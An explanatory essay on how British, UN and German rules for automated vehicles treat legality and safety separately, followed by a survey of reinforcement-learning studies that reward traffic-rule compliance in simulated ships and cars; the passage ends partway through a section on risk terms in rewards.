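After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, NHTSA is asking two separate questions: whether the car obeyed the speed limit and whether it was cautious enough. British regulators will have to consider both legality and safety before a car may drive itself. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" only if it can travel autonomously "safely and legally", and section 1 defines the two words separately.

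A vehicle travels "safely" if it travels to "an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" if it travels with an "acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". A car that always drove past stopped school buses at 50 mph in a 60 mph limit might do well on the legality test but fail the safety test. The Secretary of State for Transport must judge both for particular places and circumstances, so the same car could pass on a motorway and fail outside a school.

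A car can pass the legality test even if it will occasionally break a traffic rule, provided the risk of breaking one is low enough. The Act leaves the minister to decide how low that risk must be.

The two tests may also overlap. Cycling UK's *Self-driving vehicles* notes that the phrase "competent and careful driver" already appears in the legal definitions of careless and dangerous driving. A human who drives carelessly commits an offence even if no specific rule forbids the manoeuvre. If the same driving by an automated car counts as an infraction, as seems likely, the legality test includes a general duty of care.

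Once a car is on the road, the Act treats infractions and collisions differently. The minister can vary, suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation without the company's consent if the car commits a single traffic infraction. After a collision, the minister can do so only after also finding that the car committed an infraction, breached a requirement of its authorisation or no longer passes the self-driving test. The minister can suspend an authorisation on suspicion of any of these while investigating. The power is discretionary, so the minister need not take a fleet off the road over one illegal turn.

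### The careful and competent driver

The Act requires the minister to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles and to have "particular regard" to it when judging whether a vehicle can travel safely. The government's *Explanatory Notes* (2024) describe the Statement as a guide to whether a vehicle can drive "safely and legally", but section 1 applies it only to safety.

The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is good evidence that the second aim can be met but much weaker evidence for the first, because the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers.

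The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper published on 17 June, contains a draft Statement with ten principles. The first is that vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code. Others are that they should "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively", adapt to road and weather conditions, behave predictably, and take care around the people most at risk in a collision. A car that slowed down outside a school only after a child appeared would probably fall short of these principles, however quickly it braked.

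The department chose to describe careful driving in terms of behaviour, partly because members of the public did so. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues explain in *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* that the department commissioned their study because earlier consultation and research had shown that the benchmark lacked a clear definition. Workshop participants could readily say how a careful driver behaves, and one suggested the advanced driving test as a standard.

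Britain's driving-test agency and its vehicle certification agency have adapted the framework driving examiners use to assess behaviour so that it applies to automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering something similar for automated lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

A fleet will not necessarily be as safe as careful drivers just because each vehicle behaves like one, although the Department for Transport reasons that it will. An examiner sees a small sample of driving, and a car can drive well throughout it but still have a fault like the one that made Waymo's cars pass school buses after a software release. The comparison also assumes that a driver who passes a test can cope with situations outside it, which is more reasonable to assume of people than of software.

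### Evidence for each test

To judge legality, a regulator needs records of speed, position and signals, and a map of the rules. Suppose a British pilot fleet has 100 cars, each driving 40,000 miles a year and breaking a rule once every 10,000 miles. The fleet would commit about eight infractions a week, enough to estimate its infraction rate within a few months.

Collisions would take far longer to reveal whether the fleet was safe. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers in its American cities have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Even if the pilot fleet had none, it would need about

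$$\frac{3}{0.21}\approx14\text{ million miles}$$

before a regulator could be 95% confident that its rate was lower, which would take three and a half years. If careful drivers had half as many serious crashes as average ones, matching them would take seven years to show, again without a single serious crash.

The department rejects a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, for a similar reason. It expects British trials to be too small to support statistical conclusions in the short to medium term, and crash figures would become available only after the minister had authorised the car. It also doubts that police data are reliable enough for local comparisons.

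A company seeking authorisation will therefore have to rely on simulation, track tests and supervised driving. Most respondents to an earlier call for evidence also wanted a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. An assessor can check that the argument is complete and that the tests took place, but must still judge whether the company has considered the right hazards. For example, Uber's engineers could have written a safety case that covered pedestrians only at crosswalks.

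The draft Statement also restricts the human driving data that companies may use for comparison. The data should represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey traffic rules. This would stop a company from defending a car's speed outside a school by showing that most people drive faster there.

### A draft in late 2026

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Both Houses of Parliament must approve the Statement, and the minister cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until the Statement takes effect. By early December it still appeared to be a draft. The government expects the whole scheme to be in place in the second half of 2027.

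The Department for Transport's summary of the 2025 call for evidence reports 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. These included 11 safety and road-user groups, nine insurers and seven developers or manufacturers, but no academic institutions or disability groups. Respondents disagreed most clearly about how demanding the standard should be. Some thought matching careful human drivers was too easy for machines that never tire, and meant accepting the current number of deaths. Others thought it was realistic, and warned that a higher standard would raise costs and delay cars that could already save lives. The department agreed with the second group and set the standard at "equivalent".

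An earlier consultation produced a similar split. The UK government counted 56% of respondents in favour of the careful-driver standard and 39% against, and none of the opponents considered it too strict. CIHT, the professional body for highway engineers, argued in 2026 that Britain should set a high threshold even if it was stricter than international rules.

### Checkable criteria or an open standard

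Developers want criteria they can check in advance. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from a trade body for transport technology, supports the draft principles but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. An instruction to be "considerate" gives little help to a company that must decide how fast its cars will pass a row of parked vans. Investors may also reasonably hesitate if the answer depends on which official reads the application.

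However, several industry respondents opposed reporting near misses, which they considered neither useful nor practical for judging an automated system. Other respondents wanted such reports to be compulsory. A number of companies also called comparison with human drivers unnecessary because the international rules would already require a safety case. They were asking for fewer separate British tests as well as clearer ones.

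The argument for an open standard is that a manufacturer can use a list of criteria as a defence. Once it has met every item, it can treat any remaining danger as somebody else's problem, much as Murray did with the children who might run out from behind the minibus. An open standard also covers hazards that nobody listed, such as a woman thrown into the next lane. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, has argued that self-driving vehicles must both obey traffic rules and avoid collisions, and should not be deployed until they do.

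McLachlan and colleagues explain why the two sides are used to different kinds of law. Manufacturers follow precise regulations. A company that makes brakes, for example, must meet detailed technical requirements, but it need not ensure that anyone uses the brakes at the right moment. That duty falls on drivers, and the law governing drivers is deliberately vague. The maker of an automated car takes on both jobs, so it must also satisfy this vaguer law, which engineers have rarely had to do.

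The two positions are partly compatible. Regulators can set fixed tests as a minimum and still refuse a car that passes them all but drives carelessly. The British Act allows this because complying with traffic rules satisfies only one of its two conditions, and the draft principles are matters to consider, not fixed requirements. The remaining disagreement is about who bears the risk of hazards that the drafters did not foresee. Fixed criteria leave other road users exposed to these hazards, while an open standard requires the manufacturer to look for them and may lead to it losing its authorisation if it misses one.

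Whether there is a defence matters less to injured people in Britain than it did to Jackson. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and the victim need not prove that anyone was negligent. The insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, and the standard of care may then matter again.

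### The careful driver in Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, contains the most precise official description of a careful driver. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on motorway-type roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The maximum speed was originally 60 km/h, and an amendment raised it to 130 km/h from 2023. Like the British Act, the regulation has separate requirements for legality and safety. The system must obey the traffic rules of the country it is in, and it must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

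To show which collisions are preventable, the regulation's guidance describes a simulated "competent and careful human driver". When another vehicle cuts in, this driver acts as follows:

1. The driver ignores sideways movement of up to 0.375 metres, because vehicles normally wander that much within their lane.
2. Once the other vehicle has moved further, and a collision is less than two seconds away, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk. This figure comes from driving-simulator experiments in Japan.
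3. The driver takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, or about 7.6 m/s².

If this driver would have avoided the collision, the automated system should avoid it too.

In the motorway cut-in that broke none of the Munich group's rules, a car travelling at 22 m/s crosses the line 10 metres ahead of an automated car travelling at 30 m/s. Suppose the slower car is 1.9 metres wide and started in the middle of its lane. About 0.55 seconds before it reaches the line, it has moved 0.375 metres sideways and the gap is 14.4 metres. The model driver begins to brake 1.15 seconds after that, with 5.2 metres left, and hits the slower car at a closing speed of about 4.4 m/s.

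The collision is unpreventable by this benchmark, but an automated car that reacts within 0.3 seconds of the other car touching the line can prevent it by braking at 4.2 m/s², little more than half the deceleration the model driver reaches. A benchmark based on human reaction times can therefore classify a crash as unpreventable when an automated car could easily have avoided it.

The regulation also has a formula for cut-ins, which has the same effect here. The system must avoid the collision if the time remaining is more than

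$$\frac{v_{rel}}{2\times6}+0.35$$

seconds, where v_rel is the closing speed in metres per second. At 8 m/s the threshold is 1.02 seconds. As in the draft EU rules, the clock starts only when the other car is 30 centimetres over the line, and by then 0.95 seconds remain. A more general clause requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another, which is almost exactly RSS's fifth rule. Under that clause the car would have to brake. The checkable criteria excuse the crash, and the open one does not.

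This model driver does not slow down until the other vehicle starts to move across, even if that vehicle is closing on a lorry and its driver will obviously want to pull out. The 2022 amendments added a second model, which brakes gently when the gap becomes uncomfortably short and harder as the danger grows. Its anticipation is limited because, like the tested version of Waymo's ReD, it depends on a vehicle that the driver can already see.

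Neither UN model covers the choice of speed on a street where a child may be hidden. This omission is reasonable for roads without pedestrians, but it makes both models poor definitions of careful driving in a town. With the models' reflexes, Murray would still have driven past the minibus at 50 mph.

### The newer UN rules

The UN has since drafted rules for automated driving systems in general. Its vehicle-standards forum approved them in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported, but they are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, to the countries concerned on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A companion global technical regulation covers the same subject.

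According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the draft regulation a UN working party adopted in January requires a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers will have to present a safety case, show that their organisation manages safety properly, and report on how their systems perform in service.

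Regulation 157 sets numerical values for its careful driver, but the newer rules may leave that to manufacturers. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the concept, which it could do with a simulated reference driver or a list of behaviours (UNECE, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). The wider guidance was still in draft, with a revised version due in September, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

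This flexibility makes sense because the same rules must cover motorway lorries and city robotaxis. But it also lets a company choose the careful driver its car is compared with, perhaps one that, like NIEON, starts at the car's own speed, so assessors will need to examine the benchmark as closely as the car's results. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, similarly treats the new rules as a beginning, not as definitive validation of the technology.

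### When the tests conflict

Suppose a cyclist falls in front of an automated car on a two-lane road. The car cannot stop in time, but it could steer round her by crossing a solid white line into the empty oncoming lane. Crossing is clearly safer, but whether it is legal depends on the wording of the rule.

British regulations on double white lines let drivers cross a solid line to avoid an accident. Engineers who translated only the main rule into a formula, without its exceptions, would create a conflict between safety and legality that does not exist in the law.

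Other British rules lack such an exception. Under the Highway Code, drivers should let emergency vehicles pass "while complying with all traffic signs", so a car at a red light should not cross the stop line to let an ambulance through. Crossing would give the minister a ground to suspend the car's authorisation, whereas staying put and delaying the ambulance probably would not. The minister would be unlikely to punish a sensible manoeuvre, but a cautious manufacturer might program its cars to stay behind the line. The draft Statement contains one principle about obeying traffic law and another about minimising risk, without ranking them.

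Since 2021, section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act has required an autonomous vehicle to be able to comply with traffic rules by itself and to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid all harm, it must give human life the highest priority, and it may not use personal characteristics such as age to weigh one person's life against another's.

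The same section covers cases where a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example because a broken-down van blocks its lane beside a solid line. The car must put itself into a minimal risk condition, which normally means stopping safely. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human technical supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must refuse and remain in, or return to, a minimal risk condition.

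This procedure works for the van, where a minute's delay does little harm, but not for the fallen cyclist, whom the car would reach before the supervisor read the message. In her case the car has to rely on its accident-avoidance system and on the general German defence of necessity, which excuses breaking a rule to avert a present danger if the interest protected clearly outweighs the one harmed. To apply that defence, the car has to compare, in a fraction of a second, the danger to the cyclist with the danger to anyone in the oncoming lane.

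Regulation 157 resolved the conflict the other way. Its original text allowed a car to swerve in an emergency but not to cross a lane marking, even a broken line beside an empty lane. The restriction is easy to test and protects traffic in the next lane, so it will often be the safer choice on a motorway with fast traffic alongside. But it also forbids a car to move half a metre into an empty lane to avoid a stationary vehicle that it cannot stop for.

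## Training on rule compliance: experiments at sea and on the road

Regulators can refuse to approve a car that is legal but unsafe, because they judge legality and safety separately. Engineers who train a car by reinforcement learning have to fit everything they want from it into a single number, the reward. Suppose they reward progress and subtract a penalty λ for each breach of a specific rule:

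$$\text{reward}=\text{progress}-\lambda\times\text{violations}$$

Every rule-compliant trajectory has zero violations, so its penalty is zero. The fastest compliant trajectory therefore scores highest, and a larger λ does not change that.

### A legal 25 mph past parked cars

In a hypothetical example, a car drives down a street lined with parked cars, where the limit is 25 mph, and earns one point for each metre it covers in ten seconds.

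| Speed | Progress | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 67 | 0 | 67 |
| 25 mph | 112 | 0 | 112 |
| 30 mph | 134 | 1 | 134 − λ |

Any λ above 22 makes 25 mph the best of these speeds. If λ is a million, 25 mph still beats 15 mph by 45 points.

Now a child steps out 8 metres ahead. The car takes 0.3 seconds to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s². From 25 mph (11.18 m/s), it has 4.65 metres left when it begins to brake, and it hits her at

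$$\sqrt{11.18^2-2\times8\times4.65}\approx7.1\text{ m/s}$$

or about 16 mph. From 15 mph, it stops about 3 metres short of her. The car breaks no specific rule at either speed, so the penalty is the same for the collision and the safe stop.

A crash would normally end the drive, and the car would lose the points it could have earned afterwards, but that loss is too small to matter. If a child steps out on one pass in 10,000, and a crash ends the trip 5 km early, the expected loss is half a point per pass. Driving at 25 mph instead of 15 mph gains 45 points.

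Researchers rarely use a reward as bare as this one, so the published experiments test the argument only indirectly.

### Collision rules for ships

Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, trained a simulated container ship to reach a goal while another vessel crossed or approached its path. The traffic rules they used came from the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGS). When two powered ships are on a collision course, these regulations usually require one to give way and the other, the stand-on vessel, to hold its course and speed. If they meet head-on, both must turn to the right.

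Krasowski and Althoff wrote six rules in temporal logic, with their own numbering:

- R1: in an emergency, carry out a last-minute manoeuvre until the danger has passed. This rule overrides the others.
- R2: keep to a safe speed.
- R3, R4 and R5: give way when crossing, meeting head-on or overtaking.
- R6: as the stand-on vessel, hold course until the duty ends.

With their settings, the crossing rule has the form

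$$G\big(\text{persistent\_crossing}\Rightarrow F_{[0,130]}(\text{turn})\wedge F_{[60,200]}(\neg\text{collision\_possible})\big)$$

where F means "at some moment within this interval", in seconds. If the ship must give way and the collision course will last at least a minute, the ship has to turn right by at least 20 degrees within 130 seconds. It must also be off the collision course at some point between 60 and 200 seconds.

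They then trained three kinds of agent, the software that steers the ship:

- The baseline agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 50 for a collision. Smaller terms covered progress, speed and straying from the direct route.
- The rule-reward agent had the same reward, plus a penalty meant to encourage behaviour that complies with COLREGS.
- The safe agent had the rule-reward agent's reward, but a program checked its possible actions in advance and removed any that would break the rules.

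The program checks a give-way manoeuvre by simulating it, assuming the other ship holds its course. It rejects the manoeuvre if the ships would come too close during it or still be on a collision course at the end.

Dangerous encounters are rare in real traffic, so Krasowski and Althoff generated 2,000 at random and used 70% for training and the rest for testing. They trained each kind of agent ten times, for three million steps each time.

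### Collisions and violations

During training, about 5% of the baseline and rule-reward agents' runs ended in a collision, and that rate hardly fell. Their rule violations declined slightly but never reached zero. The safe agent had no collisions or violations at any stage. The test encounters gave these results:

| Agent | Reached goal | Collided | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
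| Rule-reward | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Safe | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |
| Baseline, actions checked only after training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Rule-reward, actions checked only after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |

The violation count includes every ten-second step in which a stand-on vessel failed to hold its course, so one long lapse can add several.

If each of the ten agents ran all 600 test encounters once, the baseline agents collided about 188 times and the rule-reward agents about 171 times. This difference could easily be chance, so the rule penalty had little clear effect on collisions. Checking actions in advance eliminated them.

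The last two rows show that the agents reached the goal about half as often when the checks were added late, probably because the checks forced them into situations they had rarely met in training.

Krasowski and Althoff also replaced one ship with an agent in each of 49 real encounters recorded off the US coast in January 2019. The baseline and rule-reward agents each collided in two of 490 runs (0.41%), and the safe agent in none. There were too few collisions to rank the agents.

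### Why the rule-reward agent kept colliding

The rule-reward agent broke more than two rules per run by the study's count, so its collisions do not show that a compliant ship would collide. Its reward also measured more than compliance, because it included the 50-point collision penalty. The "rule" penalty did not use the temporal-logic formulas. It depended on the other ship's distance, direction and speed along the line between the two ships. The agent was therefore already learning from a rough measure of danger.

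The reward itself helps to explain the collisions. Reaching the goal in 90.7% of runs and colliding in 2.85% is worth

$$0.907\times50-0.0285\times50\approx43.9$$

points per run, while the safe agent's 86.3% with no collisions is worth 43.2. On these two terms alone, the ship that sometimes collides outscores the one that never does. A collision penalty above about 77 would reverse the order. The other terms complicate this comparison, but it shows how a reward can make a few collisions worth accepting for a few more arrivals.

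Krasowski and Althoff suggest that complying with COLREGS effectively prevents collisions. It did in their tests, but their definition of compliance already included avoiding collisions. The program checked for overlapping paths before approving a give-way manoeuvre, and rule R1 required the ship to evade in an emergency.

R1 was essential because the other ship followed a nearly straight path at a nearly constant speed, and generally did not give way when it was supposed to. An agent that followed R6 without R1 would have complied with R6 by holding its course until the ships collided.

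The tests also included no hidden hazard like the child behind a parked car. They involved only two ships on open water, and the agent always knew the other ship's exact position. With three or more ships, COLREGS can require a ship to hold its course for one vessel and turn away from another, without specifying which duty takes priority.

### Rules 2 and 17

Under Rule 2 of COLREGS, obeying the other rules does not excuse a crew that neglects a precaution required by ordinary seamanship or by special circumstances. Rule 2 also allows a crew to depart from the other rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger.

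Under Rule 17, the stand-on vessel may manoeuvre once the other ship is clearly failing to give way. It must do so once the ships are so close that the other ship can no longer prevent a collision alone.

R1 is a version of this last duty. It applies when the ship, if it held its course, could meet the other vessel within three minutes, allowing for any movement the other vessel could physically make. Krasowski and Althoff formalised when the duty begins but not what it requires, because COLREGS does not specify how to minimise the risk of collision. They write that they "cannot verify risk minimizing behavior", and they designed three manoeuvres instead. The ship turns 90 degrees if the other vessel is coming almost straight at it, accelerates if the other vessel is approaching from behind and accelerating would be enough, and otherwise steers behind the other vessel's stern. Compliance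 with the give-way rules is proved, but the absence of collisions was only observed in the tests.

None of the six formulas corresponds to COLREGS Rule 2. The formula the researchers call R2 is about safe speed, which under COLREGS depends on visibility, traffic and how quickly the ship can stop. R2 accepts any speed up to the ship's maximum, so the ship cannot break it, and the researchers left it out of the checks.

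Much of the remaining wording is also hard to formalise. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that "safe distance" and "shall give way" have no standard numerical definition. It also cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which COLREGS violations were the largest contributing factor, which is a good reason to train ships to comply even if the rules are incomplete.

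### Compliance when no rule applies

In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) put temporal-logic formulas for the give-way rules into the reward and kept a separate penalty for coming too close to the other ship. They also used a search algorithm to steer the other ship, within the rules, so that the trained ship would break a rule. They then used these encounters for training.

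A ship trained on random encounters complied in 95.7% of random test scenarios. A give-way rule applied in only 21.0% of the scenarios, and the ship complied in 78.3% of those. Most of the 95.7% therefore came from scenarios where the ship had no duty to give way and so satisfied the if-then formulas automatically.

Training on the difficult encounters raised compliance to about 90% where a rule applied. On a harder set of test scenarios, it raised compliance from 36% to about 72%. However, the ships reached their goal in fewer than half of the random scenarios after this training, compared with 75% after ordinary training.

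A violation penalty for cars has the same limitation. A car receives no greater penalty for passing parked cars at 25 mph with no pedestrian on the road than for giving way correctly.

### Robustness as a reward on German motorways

Huang and colleagues used their robustness rewards to help a car avoid violations that its planner, which looked only two seconds ahead, could not foresee. For example, if a no-overtaking sign comes within that range while the car is overtaking a long lorry, the car may have no room to return to the right lane before the sign. They trained a neural network to predict the future reward from each position, and used its predictions to guide the planner.

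They trained it on 100 recorded scenes from German motorways, one rule at a time. The rules were the safe-distance rule R_G1, the rule against driving faster than traffic to the left, and a new rule requiring the car to be in the rightmost lane at a no-overtaking sign. The recordings had no such signs, so they added some.

Robustness alone made a poor reward because the car had fewer steps left to collect points as it neared its destination, so positions close to the goal looked worse than those further away. Huang and colleagues therefore added the reward for progress, which gives their system the same two basic components as the example with the parked cars.

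The network learned to look ahead. Its score for the left lane began to fall about 70 metres before the sign, compared with 50 metres when the researchers evaluated the rule directly. For R_G1, the low-scoring areas behind other vehicles spread into neighbouring lanes, perhaps because vehicles can change lanes. Huang and colleagues present these results as heat maps, without collision or violation rates, so the results do not show how much safer the car became.

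The reward also includes R_G1's three-second exception, so a car in the motorway cut-in would receive a positive reward until impact. Preventing that crash did not depend on the reward, because this system's planner ruled out colliding trajectories separately.

### "No collision" as the top rule

The indifference argument fails if the rule list itself forbids collisions. Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, put such a rule at the top of theirs. They wanted a car to learn when it may cross a solid line, which German law normally forbids but allows when something blocks the lane. Their three rules were

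$$G(\text{no\_collision}),\quad G(\text{in\_lane}),\quad G(\text{no\_out\_road})$$

A trajectory scored −1 for each rule it broke and 0 for each rule it kept. When the car approached an obstacle, the system cut the weight of the two lower rules to a tenth or less, so that leaving the lane incurred only a small penalty.

Bogdoll and colleagues built 1,000 scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator, each with an object blocking an 80-metre route. The best system combined a flexible reward with choosing whole trajectories instead of separate steering and speed commands. It usually got round the obstacle, and most of its failures came from returning to its lane too early. The researchers measured how far the car got and whether it finished in the correct lane, but published no collision rate. The car could not learn to approach more slowly, because they fixed its target speed and let it choose only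 its sideways position.

G(no_collision) looks like the other two formulas, but it specifies an outcome, while they are rules about conduct. Including it may well be a good idea, but a system trained with it is no longer learning only from compliance with those rules.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses separate terms for traffic rules and collisions. The collision penalty is large enough to dominate every other objective.

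The no-collision formula, scored as −1 or 0, also gives a near miss the same score as a safe pass. A car that misses a child by ten centimetres at 25 mph scores 0, and so does a car on an empty street. The system can therefore learn to slow down only from runs in which it hits someone. In the example with the parked cars, the system loses 45 points on every pass by slowing to 15 mph, and a child steps out on one pass in 10,000. The collision penalty would have to exceed 450,000 points to make slowing worthwhile. Over 20,000 training passes at 25 mph, the system would hit a child twice on average, with about a one-in-seven chance of hitting no one.

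Engineers can make a child step out on every training pass, much as Krasowski and Althoff included a dangerous encounter in every voyage. A penalty of 46 points would then be enough to make the car slow down. But the car would learn to creep past every row of parked cars, because a child always appeared in training. The right penalty depends on how often training includes the hazard, so the engineers have to know how common the hazard is on real streets.

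### Can robustness measure closeness?

Defenders of temporal logic can reply that −1 or 0 is an unnecessarily crude score. Suppose that the rule requires the car to stay more than a metre from every pedestrian:

$$G\,(d(t)>1)$$

The robustness is the smallest distance in metres during the drive, minus one. A car that passes a child at 1.1 metres scores +0.1, and one that passes at 3 metres scores +2. The system can now learn from near misses, without having to hit anyone. In a simulator, the score can also use the position of a child whom the car's sensors cannot detect. This score is an improvement, but it has several weaknesses.

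One limitation is that the score depends on distance but not speed. If a child stays behind a parked vehicle, 1.5 metres from the moving car's path, the moving car scores +0.5 whether it passes at 15 or 25 mph.

A rule about time to collision would take speed into account. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing automated cars, defines one for pedestrians and cyclists. For the child 8 metres ahead in the earlier example, the time to collision would be 0.7 seconds at 25 mph and 1.2 seconds at 15 mph if she were in the car's path. But while she stands beside the path, the car is not on course to hit her, so there is no time to collision to measure.

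Once the car hits someone, distance also cannot distinguish a gentle bump from a fatal crash, because it is zero in both. Chang and colleagues therefore score collisions by kinetic energy, which is about ten times higher at 16 mph than at 5 mph. They also refined plain robustness for cars that leave the road. The area of the car outside the road stops growing once the whole car is off it, so they added a term for the car's distance from the road.

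Combining rules with "and" can hide an improvement, because only the lowest score counts. If the conditions are "speed below 25 mph" and "distance above 1 metre", a car passing a child at 1.5 metres scores min(1, 0.5) = 0.5 at 24 mph and min(10, 0.5) = 0.5 at 15 mph, so slowing down does not raise the score. Müller and colleagues reduce this problem by converting distances, angles and speeds into approximate times, but the formula still returns only the lowest value.

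Averaging, the drawback Bozkurt and colleagues pointed out, is a more serious weakness. A car that normally passes children at 1.5 metres scores +0.5 each time, and −1 if it hits one. Avoiding that crash therefore gains 1.5 points, while keeping ten centimetres further away on 10,000 passes gains 1,000, more than 600 times as much.

Keeping a greater distance is not always safer either, since an abrupt swerve can be more dangerous than a close pass at a steady speed. Chang and colleagues compared their ranked rules with people's choices between pairs of trajectories. The rules matched the majority's choice about 81% of the time, close to the 84% or so for individual people. But where several pedestrians came close to the car, the rules ranked swerving away higher because it gained distance, while most people preferred the car to hold its course.

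Engineers could instead change the reward for progress. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) argues that a car should not earn points for high speed when it is close to a collision. This would remove the advantage of driving faster near a child in plain view, but it would work for a hidden child only if "close to a collision" included possible collisions with people the car cannot see.

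### A reward based on the Highway Code

More detailed rules could also narrow the range of legal speeds. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, tried this with parts of Britain's Highway Code. Their driving model takes in camera images and text and outputs throttle and steering commands. The Code advises drivers to adapt their speed to the conditions, and the researchers turned this advice into a rule that the car must not exceed the lowest of four limits, one each for the road layout, nearby road users, the weather and visibility.

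Two further rules cover following distance and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. An action earns +1 for each applicable rule it satisfies and −1 for each it breaks. The researchers average these scores, add a small bonus for passing, and subtract a penalty for differing from an expert driver, which is another computer program.

They first trained the model to copy the expert, and then with this reward. The best version raised the share of rule checks passed from 92.9% to 97.6%. The model trained only to copy the expert never slowed when it had to give way, but after training with the reward it slowed in every test case. On icy roads, compliance with the speed rule rose from 43.6% to 100%. The score for following distance improved only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale from −1 to +1.

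Dagda and colleagues tested the model on about 3,600 recorded images from CARLA. The model never drove the car through a whole scene, so they could not measure collisions. They counted a failure to give way whether or not a collision would have followed. To judge this, they checked whether the car began to slow as required, so a car that started braking too late could pass.

Their reward has no term for progress, so it does not automatically favour the fastest legal speed. If the limit beside the parked cars were 15 mph, driving at 15 or 10 would satisfy the speed rule equally, and the penalty for differing from the expert program would determine the car's speed. The car would then be about as careful as that program, from which it had evidently not learned to slow down on ice or give way to pedestrians.

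## Adding an explicit risk term to the reward

A reward that only encourages progress and penalizes rule violations gives a car no reason to slow down until it is about to break a rule. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty that grows with danger, which gives the car a reason to slow down earlier.

The proposal to add a risk term starts from a failure that earlier researchers had described. When a stationary obstacle blocks the route, a person would wait, but a trained car may drive into it. The car loses points for every moment without progress, and these losses eventually exceed the penalty for a crash. A larger crash penalty only makes the car wait longer before it crashes.

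Most earlier rewards penalise only collisions. Abouelazm and colleagues cite one by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) as an example. A few also penalise near misses, a short headway (the time gap to the vehicle ahead) or a short time to collision (the distance divided by the closing speed). Abouelazm and colleagues accept that these additions made cars safer but consider them too simple for real traffic, partly because they treat movement as one-dimensional.

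The reward in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* measures danger mainly by time to collision, with a penalty when that time falls below two seconds. If a car follows one metre behind another at the same speed, the gap is not closing, so the time to collision is infinite and this penalty is zero. The reward therefore needs a separate headway term to discourage tailgating.

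### Where risk sits in the hierarchy

Abouelazm and colleagues arrange their reward in levels. With their published settings, the points are roughly as follows.

| Level | What it covers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| End of the drive | Collision | −25 to −50, depending on speed |
| | Leaving the road | −50 |
| | Reaching the goal | +25 or +50 |
| L0 | Traffic rules, such as speed limits and red lights | −1 per step in violation |
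| L1 | Progress | Up to +1 per step |
| L1* | Risk | Down to −1 per step |
| L2 | Keeping to the desired speed and the lane centre | Down to about −0.25 per step |
| L3 | Comfort | Down to about −0.06 per step |

Traffic rules rank above risk and progress, which rank equally. But the reward adds the levels together, so the ranking is not strict, unlike Halder and colleagues'. The reward for a step at full speed is as large as the penalty for a rule violation. Abouelazm and colleagues keep the weight on progress high because a car that gets little reward for moving may learn never to move.

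### How the risk term works

The calculation has four steps:

1. Classify each nearby object as a vehicle going the same way, an oncoming vehicle, a crossing vehicle or a stationary obstacle.
2. Compare its distance with a fixed clearance of 2 metres lengthways and 0.5 metres sideways. This gives a geometric penalty.
3. Calculate a dynamic penalty that depends on speed. For everything except crossing vehicles, this uses a clearance adapted from RSS.
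4. Take half of each penalty, add them, and count only the object with the highest total.

The formula that converts distance into a penalty is

$$P=\frac{1}{(1+X^{a}+Y^{b})^{4}}$$

X is the lengthways gap between the two vehicles divided by the desired lengthways clearance, and Y is the same ratio for the sideways gap and clearance. The exponents a and b are 2 or 4, depending on which direction matters more.

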